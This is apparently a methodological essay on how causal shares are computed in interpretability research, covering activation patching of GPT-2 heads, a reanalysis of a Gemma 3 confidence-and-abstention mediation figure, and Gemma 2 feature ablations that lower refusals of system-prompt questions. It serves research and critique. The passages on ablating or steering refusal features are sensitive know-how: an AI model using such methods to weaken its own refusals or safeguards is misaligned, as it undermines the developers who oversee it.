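Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of such sentences. One of these heads, L9H9, is the name mover at position 9 in layer 9 (both counts start at zero). Inserting its activity from the Mary-and-John sentence into a run on the three-name sentence gives a pure indirect effect of 2.575, which multiplies Mary's odds against John by about 13. The reverse insertion, which removes the head's Mary-and-John activity, gives a total indirect effect of 0.294 and divides those odds by about 1.3.

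| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

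For L9H6, even the sign of the effect depends on the direction of the intervention. Adding its activity to the three-name run shifts the output toward Mary, but so does removing it from the ordinary run. The pure effects of the three name movers sum to 4.48, more than the model's average logit difference, while their total effects sum to 0.20.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout are called backup name movers.

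Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their ordinary output to keep them from responding, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

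Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found attention layers compensating for one another in models trained without it. The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that Pythia-1B, another language model, compensates imperfectly for the loss of many heads in later layers.

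Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same local influence on the output and the same effect when removed alone. They therefore rank heads by how much their effect grows after the name movers are removed. Under this method, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first.

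These backups explain only part of L9H9's negative interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, including L10H10, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Some other backups do respond. L10H2's total indirect effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, and L11H2 goes from hurting the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The negative name mover L10H7 changes even more, from −1.25 to 0.27, so much of the compensation comes from a head that stops opposing the right answer.

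### Context-dependent and harmful heads

L5H5 has the opposite profile. Removing it causes a drop of 1.08, more than removing any name mover does, but its activity has almost no effect when placed in a run on the three-name sentence. L5H5 helps the model avoid John, which is not useful when the sentence contains no Mary for the name movers to copy. Nine heads help detect the repeated name. All nine are among the model's top 26 heads by total indirect effect, but only L5H5 is by pure indirect effect, at number 19. The four backups that resemble name movers rank higher by pure effect (4 to 12) than by total effect (15 to 128).

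The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the correct name in both directions of patching. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may hedge the model's predictions and so reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. Their negative effect also depends on other heads, and falls by half without the S-inhibition head L8H6. Each negative name mover would have a negative share, so the positive shares of the other heads would have to add up to more than 100% for the total to be 100%.

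### Removing part costs more than removing everything

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched whole groups of heads with their activity from the three-name sentences.

| Heads patched | Fall in logit difference | Share of the fall for all heads |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 | 129% |
| The other 118 | 1.44 | 39% |
| All 144 | 3.68 | 100% |

The two groups' shares sum to 168%. The circuit's share alone exceeds 100%, and the pattern holds on most individual pairs as well as on average: on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, patching every head reduced the logit difference less than patching only the circuit. This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads reverses when the circuit is patched. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, so they help the model, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has been patched, so by then they were pushing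 the model toward the wrong name.

The difference between those two effects is the cross-interaction, −2.52. Because it describes losses from removal, it is negative when groups depend on each other, whereas the additive interaction in the refusal models was positive in that case. It is positive when groups back each other up, since each matters more when the other is gone.

As in the refusal models, the split depends on the order of removal. Patching the circuit first gives it a share of 129% and the other heads −29%. Patching the other heads first gives them 39% and the circuit 61%. Shapley averaging gives the circuit 95% and the other heads 5%, but that 5% is the average of two large effects in opposite directions, −29% and 39%.

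With more than two groups there are more interactions to assign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

loss from patching a set = sum of the members' total indirect effects + sum of the cross-interactions of every pair, triple and larger group in the set

For the 26 heads of the circuit, the second sum has about 67 million terms. Patching these heads one at a time produces losses that sum to 5.66, while patching them all together produces a loss of 4.75. The gap of 0.91 is the net result of positive and negative interactions, so its modest size doesn't show that the heads work independently.

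The separate shares can also add up to less than the whole. In a task where GPT-2 must choose a year later than a given one, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed two MLPs, the blocks that process each word position separately between the attention layers. Removing one lowered performance by 0.374 and removing the other lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, so the separate shares are 34% and 47% of the joint effect. The two MLPs overlap in function, so each partly compensates when the other is removed.

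Vig and colleagues found a far larger shortfall when they studied gender bias in GPT-2 small. The pure indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap probably comes from the scale they used. They measured proportional increases in a ratio, and such increases compound. If each neuron multiplied the ratio by a fixed factor, regardless of the others, the neurons would not interact on a logarithmic scale, but many small increases that sum to 4.0 would still produce a combined effect of about 54.

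### How the comparison prompt limits the interaction

The interaction can't be arbitrarily large. Let s run from 0 to 1 as a head's activity moves from its baseline value to its new one, let t do the same for everything that bypasses the head, and let g(s, t) be the outcome. The total indirect effect is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and the pure one is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives

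INT = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²g / ∂s ∂t) ds dt

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the head's influence changes as the bypass moves. From this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the bound

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C

where ‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ are the distances that the head's output and its bypass move, and C is the greatest curvature of the outcome anywhere in the region that the four runs span. Halving both movements cuts the bound to a quarter or less. One source of curvature is normalization, in which later layers divide the stream by its overall size, so that a large contribution from one head weakens the others.

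Researchers choose the comparison prompt, so they partly control both movements. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by pure effect and again by total effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Comparison prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
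| Name the indirect object | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Choose a later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name the indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name the indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choose a later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The prompts in the year task differ by only two digits, yet the rankings in GPT-2 XL hardly agree, so similar wording does not guarantee agreement. A researcher has to run both directions to check whether the rankings agree.

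Choosing a closer prompt can also make the comparison miss relevant heads. If the two names are swapped, both sentences contain a repeated name, so the comparison no longer tests the heads that detect repetition. L5H5, which ranks second by total indirect effect with the three-name prompts, then falls out of the top 26. Similarly, a comparison between two requests that both concern the model itself might yield a stable percentage but miss most of what the self-representation does.

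### Every counterfactual can be run

In medicine, one can always suspect that a strange percentage reflects missing knowledge, because nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A network can be rerun on the same sentence without earlier runs affecting later ones. For a given sentence and head, we can therefore do all four runs and measure each logit difference exactly. L9H9's two effects still differ by more than two points, and neither missing runs nor a hidden common cause can explain the difference.

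The published margins of error are about 0.07 for L9H9's pure effect and 0.04 for its total effect. They describe how well the 1,000 sentence pairs represent all such pairs. They are small because the sample is large, even though for 22 of the 26 circuit heads the pure effect varies between pairs by more than its average. A single percentage for a head is therefore also an average over sentences on which the head may do quite different things.

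A researcher can run any one combination of patched and unpatched heads, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, too many to run. This limit doesn't explain why L9H9's two effects differ, because measuring both takes only four runs.

### Whether patched states are realistic

A critic might reply that some of these runs should not count, because the network would never enter such a state by itself. When a researcher inserts L9H9's activity into the three-name run, one head pushes the output toward "Mary" even though that name isn't in the sentence. Perhaps the 2.575 measures how GPT-2 responds to an incoherent internal state.

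*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that supporters of patching in values from another input argue that zero and mean ablation take a model too far from states it could reach.

But values from real inputs can also combine into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' natural values fill a disk of radius 1, and two inputs lie on its edge, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, about 1.41 from the center. The researchers also found that three common intervention methods pushed trained models' activations away from their natural distribution.

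Such a departure can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the direction in which the activations moved, but it can also mislead researchers. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, and they patch an input so that it changes class. The patch works only by activating a unit that no natural input of either class activates. A researcher who saw only the output would think the patch had confirmed how the network normally decides.

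Both of L9H9's effects involve a mixed state, so realism does not settle which is right. In the noising run, the sentence mentions Mary and John while L9H9 carries information about somebody else. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from such states depends on the claim. The backup heads' response is a distortion if the claim is about which heads produce "Mary" in an ordinary run, but it is part of the answer if the claim is about what happens when somebody disables the name movers.

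### Pinning the backups

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a measure that stops other heads from compensating. The paper starts from a standard example in philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw makes no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without her throw.

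The measure does the same with components downstream of the ones a researcher patches. It pins some of these, called witnesses, to the values they had before the patch:

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))

This is the total indirect effect with the witnesses W held at their ordinary values in both runs. Since nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, the measure averages over many sets of patched components and witnesses.

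| Heads | Ordinary total indirect effect | With witnesses and averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The ordinary measure makes the backup heads appear five times as important as the heads they back up. The new measure reverses the order, which *Slaying the Hydra* presents as the intuitive result.

The new figures depend on a further convention, which defines a component's effect as the effect it would have if chosen downstream components could not respond, averaged over a chosen distribution of sets. A researcher must decide which components may serve as witnesses, how many to pin and how often to draw sets of each size. In one version, a head's score is the average result for sampled sets that contain it minus the average for sets of the same size that do not. Unlike Shapley's rule, this one does not guarantee a score of zero for a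 head with no causal role.

The share of 1.16, measured with the backup heads pinned, is probably more informative than 0.14 for learning which heads copied the name in an ordinary run. For someone who plans to delete the name movers and then use the model, 0.14 is the better forecast, because nothing will pin the backups in the edited model. A developer who removes a self-representation in the hope of reducing refusals would also get a better forecast from the share measured without pinning.

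Pinning also did not generally help find better circuits. The same researchers trained a search method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the circuits it found on how well they perform the task alone, how much the model's performance on the task drops without them, and how little their removal harms other tasks. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the third score but lowered the other two. Patching large sets of heads first and then smaller ones improved all three scores on every model compared with patching single heads throughout, so most of the benefit came from testing heads in groups.

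## Confidence and abstention in Gemma 3: a published figure of 67 percent

Researchers measured the shares in GPT-2 by running the crossed conditions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) instead used regressions to estimate a mediated share of 67.1% for Gemma 3 27B. The study tested whether language models use an internal sense of confidence when choosing to answer a question or abstain.

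They turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a multiple-choice test and gave 1,000 of the questions to four models, including Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study had four phases:

- In Phase 1, the models chose among four answers and could not abstain. The probability a model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often such answers are right, served as its confidence.
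- In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
- In Phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma's confidence on 500 of the questions.
- In Phase 4, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

The 67.1% comes from Phase 3. To find a direction for steering, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a margin for each question by subtracting Gemma's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer. They took 25 correctly answered questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, and subtracted the average activations for the low-margin set from those for the high-margin set.

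Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Steering in this direction raised the rate to 66.5% under the strongest push toward low confidence and lowered it to 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

### Multiplying coefficients

Kumaran and colleagues then asked how steering produced this swing, and proposed two mediators. The confidence shift is the change steering causes in a question's margin. The policy shift is the change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. To calculate the policy shift, they fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with steering, then took the difference between the curves at each trial's confidence.

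Their regressions, leaving out constants and error terms, are

M₁ = a₁X

M₂ = a₂X

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

X is the steering strength, which ranges from −2 to 2. M₁ is the confidence shift, and M₂ is the policy shift. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A separate regression on steering alone gives the total effect, c.

The indirect effect through a mediator is the product of two coefficients. Each unit of steering raises the margin by about 0.107, and each unit of margin lowers the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15, so the effect through confidence is 0.107 × −5.15 = −0.55. Social scientists have long used this product method, which gives the exact indirect effect in linear models without interaction.

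The outcome regression has no term for steering multiplied by a mediator, so in this model a given shift in confidence changes the log-odds by the same amount at every steering strength. VanderWeele gives the linear formula with such a term. If the term's coefficient is θ, the indirect effect per unit of steering is a₁(b₁ + θX), where X is the steering strength the researcher holds fixed while changing the mediator. The pure and total indirect effects therefore differ unless θ is zero.

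The policy shift may still include some interaction. If steering makes abstention more sensitive to confidence, then steering and confidence interact, but the analysis attributes the change to a mediator called policy.

### Parts that sum to 132 percent

The published effects, per unit of steering, are as follows.

| Path | Effect on log-odds | Divided by the reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | −0.55 | 67.1% |
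| Policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct effect | −0.32 | 39% |
| Sum of the three | −1.09 | 132% |
| Reported total effect | −0.82 | 100% |

Kumaran and colleagues write that the two indirect paths together account for 93.3% of the total effect. The direct effect is 39% of the reported total, although a reader would naturally expect it to be the remaining 6.7%.

They acknowledge that the parts do not sum exactly to the total and attribute this to the logit link (the conversion between probabilities and log-odds in logistic regression). They add that the relative contributions "remain interpretable".

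### Coefficients that grow without interaction

In the earlier cases, the pure or total effects failed to add up because causes interacted. Effects measured in log-odds can fail to add up even without interaction or confounding, a property called non-collapsibility.

*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example of a randomized treatment for patients who differ in one characteristic that affects the outcome. At every value of that characteristic, treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by exactly 10. It raises the probability from 4.7% to 33.2% for one type of patient, and from 88.1% to 98.7% for another. But if researchers pool all patients regardless of the characteristic, the odds are only about 1.6 times as high with treatment as without it.

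Both figures are correct. Many patients in the example are almost certain to have the outcome or almost certain not to, so treatment barely changes their probabilities. Averaging the probabilities before converting them to odds gives a smaller odds ratio than comparing similar patients. Differences and ratios of probabilities do not have this problem.

The Gemma analysis makes the same kind of switch. The total effect comes from a regression that pools all questions at a given steering strength, while the three parts come from a regression that also includes the mediators. Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, explain why the coefficients grow. Logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. When a new variable explains some of the outcome, the unexplained variance cannot shrink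 as it would in linear regression, so the whole scale stretches instead. This happens even if the new variable is unrelated to the exposure.

For a single continuous mediator, they give a correction that puts the total effect on the stretched scale:

c_rescaled = c × √(1 + b²σ² / 3.29)

Here σ² is the variance in the mediator that the exposure does not explain. To turn 0.82 into 1.09, the square root has to be 1.33. If we extend the formula to two mediators, their remaining variation would have to move the log-odds by a standard deviation of about 1.6. That is possible, so the logit link could account for the entire excess. But an interaction missing from the regression could also distort the sum, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the sum alone.

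The policy shift may account for much of the excess. Kumaran and colleagues reran the analysis to check whether question difficulty explained the result. They describe the confidence shift as the only mediator in these reruns, and its share was 71.0% in one and 70.5% in the other. In both, the indirect and direct effects sum to about 106% of the total effect, much closer to 100% than in the original analysis.

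The policy shift's 26.2% is doubtful for another reason. Going from the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering changes this mediator by only 4 × 0.0038 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of predicted abstention. It accounts for a quarter of the estimated effect because its coefficient in the outcome regression is 56.6, so a one-point change in the mediator moves the log-odds of abstention by 0.57. But at any abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%, a one-point change in probability moves the log-odds by at most 0.15. The policy variable is probably a proxy for something else that affects abstention.

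### Whether the relative contributions are interpretable

Rijnhart and colleagues compare three formulas for the proportion mediated. In linear regression the three agree, but for Gemma they give different results.

| Formula | Confidence shift | Both mediators together |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect / total effect | 67% | 93% |
| Indirect effect / sum of all the parts | 50% | 71% |
| 1 − direct effect / total effect | Not separable | 61% |

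They tested the formulas on simulated data in which the true share was 37.5%. With a continuous mediator and an outcome that occurred half the time, dividing by the sum of the parts was off by 0.3 percentage points on average. Dividing by the total effect, as Kumaran and colleagues did, gave a share 3.2 points too high, and the third formula gave a share 4.4 points too low. The formulas disagree far more for Gemma than in these simulations.

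The claim about relative contributions is therefore partly right. The effects of −0.55, −0.22 and −0.32 come from the same outcome regression, so it is reasonable to compare them, and the effect of confidence is the largest. But the 67.1% figure is the confidence effect as a share of a total from a different regression. Confidence accounts for about half of the sum of the three effects.

Even that half may not be a valid causal share. VanderWeele warns that in logistic regression, when the outcome is more common than about 10%, neither the product method nor subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives valid direct and indirect effects. Gemma abstained well above that rate at most steering strengths. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2015 book by VanderWeele to support interpreting relative contributions, but Rijnhart and colleagues cite the same book for the suggestion that, above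 10%, researchers should use the estimated indirect effect only to test whether mediation exists, and not interpret its size.

One remedy is to define the effects as differences in probability from the start. *Mediation analysis for logistic regression with interactions* gives such a definition alongside one in log-odds. A share computed from probabilities would at least describe how many abstentions change, but it would bring back the interaction that the log-odds model leaves out.

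### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a model abstains more often if its confidence is low and also if the prompt urges caution. With neither cause present, the log-odds of abstaining are −4, and each cause adds 3. (These numbers are invented.)

| Causes present | Log-odds | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| Low confidence | −1 | 0.269 |
| Cautious prompt | −1 | 0.269 |
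| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

In log-odds, the total effect is 6, and each cause contributes 3 regardless of order, so there is no interaction. Low confidence accounts for exactly half of the effect.

Measured in probabilities, the total effect is 0.881 − 0.018 = 0.863. If low confidence comes first, it adds 0.269 − 0.018 = 0.251, or 29% of the total. If it comes second, it adds 0.881 − 0.269 = 0.612, or 71%. The interaction is 0.881 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.018 = 0.361, although the model has not changed.

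The interaction is negative on a third scale, the risk ratio. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for interaction in differences, risk ratios and odds ratios. Each cause alone multiplies the probability of abstaining by about 15. If the risk ratios multiplied, both causes together would increase it 223-fold, but the actual increase is 49-fold. The same four probabilities therefore show positive interaction in differences, negative interaction in risk ratios and none in odds ratios. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out, if two variables both cause an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on the additive scale of risk, the multiplicative scale, or both.

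The scale also matters for Gemma's measured abstention rates. Gemma abstains 28% of the time without steering. The strongest low-confidence steering raises that rate by 38 percentage points and the strongest high-confidence steering lowers it by 21, so lowering confidence seems to have almost twice the effect of raising it. The two changes are nearly equal in log-odds, at +1.62 and −1.65.

If confidence accounted for exactly half of the total change in log-odds, its share of the 59.5-point fall in abstention would be 65% or 35%, depending on whether it is counted first or second, treating the overall abstention rates as if they belonged to a single question. A regression without interaction in log-odds therefore doesn't give a unique share of the abstentions.

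Switching from probabilities to log-odds does not always help much. In the second refusal model, where either part alone was nearly enough for refusal, the self-representation's share was 17% or 78% in probabilities and 26% or 69% in log-odds. The ceiling on probabilities caused part of the apparent redundancy, but most of it remains in log-odds.

If each of two causes raises the outcome whether or not the other is present, some stretching of the outcome scale will always make their effects add exactly. So finding such a scale is weak evidence that the causes work separately, unless there was an independent reason to use that scale. Stretching cannot remove an interaction that reverses the direction of a cause's effect. The average effect of the name mover L9H6 in GPT-2 reversed in this way.

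One reason to use log-odds for language models is that a logit difference, the measure used for GPT-2, is already in log-odds. Probabilities are more useful for someone who wants to know how many questions will go unanswered. A percentage should come with its scale because the two scales suit different questions.

### A mediator that almost determines the outcome

The confidence shift is also very close to the abstention it is supposed to explain. Kumaran and colleagues ran Gemma with greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable option. Gemma therefore abstains when the margin is negative, meaning that the abstention option is more probable than every answer.

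Suppose a question has an unsteered margin of 0.10 and steering lowers it by 0.15. The new margin is −0.05, so Gemma abstains. If the margin had started at 0.20, the same shift would have left it at 0.05 and Gemma would have answered. The starting margin and the shift together determine whether Gemma abstains, leaving nothing for a separate decision policy or a direct effect to explain.

If the researchers had used the steered margin itself as the mediator, its share would have been essentially 100%. Their regression includes how far each margin moved but not where it started, which is presumably why it assigns some of the effect to other paths. Neither 67% nor 100% measures how much of the effect passed through an earlier estimate of whether the answer was right. Measuring that would require an earlier mediator, such as a representation that exists before the model compares answering with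 abstaining.

### What the study establishes about confidence

Phase 3 shows that activity along the steered direction can change the abstention rate, by 59.5 percentage points between the two steering extremes. This result doesn't depend on the mediation analysis, but the other phases are needed to show that models normally use confidence to decide whether to abstain.

Phase 2 provides some of that evidence. The models could not abstain in Phase 1, so their confidence there could not simply reflect a decision to abstain. It still predicted which questions they would later decline. For Gemma, a rise of 0.1 in confidence went with a 43% reduction in the odds of abstaining. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. These are correlations, but they come from unsteered models.

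In Phase 4, abstention rose with the instructed threshold, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted it. Gemma rarely abstained under the original prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question at the 100% threshold.

The measured confidence does not capture everything relevant to abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 predicted later abstention well beyond what its output probabilities and stated confidence predicted together. The researchers do not know what this extra information is.

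"Confidence" may also be the wrong name for what they steered. They built the direction from Phase 2 activations, when abstaining was already an option, and the low-margin questions were by definition those on which Gemma was closer to abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent readiness to answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right.

Kumaran (2026) draws this distinction directly in a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, and only later chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while confidence calculated from output probabilities predicted both about equally well. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often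 the model withdrew its answers.

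## Self-reference and self-preservation in Gemma: what ablation and steering found

Labels such as "self-reference" and "self-preservation" are even looser than "confidence". They can cover self-representation and self-interest, but also a refusal to discuss oneself, as when a model declines to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). A trained confidentiality rule could produce such a refusal even if the prospect of being shut down had no effect on the model's behavior.

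### Ablating self-reference features in Gemma 2

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, published in November 2026, tested Gemma-2-9B-IT with three kinds of prompt. The harmful prompts were requests for help with topics such as drugs, weapons and hacking, and the neutral prompts were factual questions. The self-reference prompts were questions about the model's configuration, such as its system prompt or the rules that govern its refusals. They did not cover shutdown or replacement, so the experiment is about the model's refusal to discuss itself.

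For each kind of refusal, the researchers ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 and measured the refusal rate.

| Prompts | No ablation | Self-reference features ablated | Harmful-content features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Harmful | 100% | 95% | 55% |
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ablating random features changed nothing, so the effects are specific to the chosen features. But there were only 20 self-reference prompts, so the 35% refusal rate is based on 7 refusals. Sampling error alone gives that rate a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 57%.

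The refusal rate comes from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases and also counts softer deflections. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge how far the replies complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. By this measure, ablating the self-reference features raised compliance by only 0.20, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.55. The judge also sorted the replies into types:

| Type of reply to self-reference prompts | Before ablation | After ablation |
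|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

The same ablation reduced refusals by 65 points as measured by the phrase counter, by 25 points counting only formal refusals, and by 10 points counting deflections too. Gemma's replies mostly stopped sounding like refusals but disclosed little more. Some of the prompts may also have given Gemma little to disclose. Before any ablation, one reply was that a language model does not have hidden instructions in the way a program might.

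The choice of outcome changes which features seem more important. Ablating the self-reference features reduced refusals of self-reference prompts by 65 points, while ablating the harmful-content features reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 45 points. The order reverses for judged compliance, where the harmful-content features had an effect of 0.85, with an interval that excludes zero, and the self-reference features had an effect of 0.20.

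### Why 65, 14 and near zero are not rival estimates

The researchers also activated the self-reference features on 50 benign prompts, setting each feature to its average level on self-reference prompts. Gemma then refused 7 of the 50 (14%). Activating random features produced no refusals in 150 trials. In a typical refusal, Gemma wrote that, as a large language model, it could not personally learn or experience things. This describes what Gemma is but expresses no wish to protect itself.

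The three results (65%, 14% and almost nothing) measure different things, so they are not competing estimates of how much self-reference contributes to refusal.

| Result | Prompts | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65-point fall | 20 about the model | Features ablated | Refusal rate |
| 14-point rise | 50 benign | Features activated | Refusal rate |
| 0.20-point rise | 20 about the model | Features ablated | Judged compliance, from 0 to 5 |

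The falls and rises in the refusal rate resemble a total and a pure indirect effect, respectively. Treating them as such would give an interaction of 65 − 14 = 51 points. This is weak evidence at best, because ablation set the features to zero, which may not be their usual level on benign prompts, and the two sets of prompts were not matched pairs. The compliance result cannot be included in the calculation because it is on a different scale.

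*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined eleven categories of refusal and also found that the results depended on the intervention. Steering along any category's direction had nearly the same effect on refusal rates, which suggests a single shared mechanism. But ablating the direction for safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in four other categories, including requests that treat the model as a person, which suggests that there are several mechanisms.

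### The missing joint ablation

To calculate the interaction between the self-reference and harmful-content features, the researchers would have to ablate both sets together. They report no such run. For the self-reference prompts, this leaves one of the four cells empty:

| Self-reference features | Harmful-content features | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 100% |
| Ablated | Intact | 35% |
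| Intact | Ablated | 100% |
| Ablated | Ablated | Unknown (x) |

In percentage points, the interaction is

INT = 100 − 35 − 100 + x = x − 35

The interaction could be anything from −35 to +65 percentage points, depending on x, the refusal rate when both sets of features are ablated. If x is 35, there is no interaction, and the harmful-content features contribute nothing to these refusals. If x is 0, the harmful-content features produce the 35% of refusals that remain when only the self-reference features are ablated. In that case, the self-reference features' share of the joint effect is 100% if they are restored first and 65% if they are restored last. Ablating the harmful-content features alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the refusal rate stays at 100% in both.

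In one other experiment, the researchers activated both kinds of representation at once by adding a harmful-content direction while Gemma processed self-reference prompts. But Gemma already refused all of those prompts, so the refusal rate could not rise. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) intervened jointly on a persona direction and a refusal direction in two other models, and found that how the two interact depends on the layer.

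Even a joint ablation on these prompts would not show how large the interaction is for the report's opening example, a request for a script that retrains the model. That request is about the model and may also look dangerous, whereas each prompt in the Gemma study belongs to only one of these categories. The interaction could be small for both categories and still be large for requests that combine them.

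### How the effects changed by layer

The researchers repeated the ablations at two more of Gemma's 42 layers. The table gives the change in judged compliance when they ablated each set of features on its own kind of prompt.

| Layer | Self-reference features | Harmful-content features |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| 20 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| 31 | +0.20 | +0.75 |

The self-reference features seem to matter more than the harmful-content features at layer 9, but less at the later layers. The small samples make the self-reference column hard to interpret, but the harmful-content features clearly have a larger effect at layers 20 and 31 than at layer 9.

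At layer 31, ablating the harmful-content features also raised compliance with self-reference prompts by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35), three times the effect of ablating the self-reference features there. This is probably because the contents of both feature sets change with depth. At layer 9, the strongest harmful-content features concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides. By layer 31, they concerned apologies and safety warnings, which are part of the wording of any refusal.

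The researchers think the different profiles are evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. The result at layer 31 weakens this argument, because a shared mechanism late in the network would also explain why "harmful-content" features affect both kinds of refusal.

The label "self-reference" is also loose. Of the 15 strongest self-reference features at layer 20, only two were directly about AI models or policies, while six were about the general form of questions and answers. The 65-point fall is therefore the effect of intervening on a set of features that researchers selected because they respond to certain prompts, and only part of that set looks like a self-representation.

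### How strongly to steer

When the researchers added the harmful-content direction to self-reference prompts, Gemma still refused more than 80% of them, but its wording changed. The table shows the number of content-safety expressions, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", per 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Steering strength | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Gemma-2-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
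| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

In the larger model, the effect at strength 2 is more than five times the effect at 0.5. In the smaller model, it peaks at strength 1 and then declines as the text becomes less coherent. A percentage calculated from any one row would apply only to that strength.

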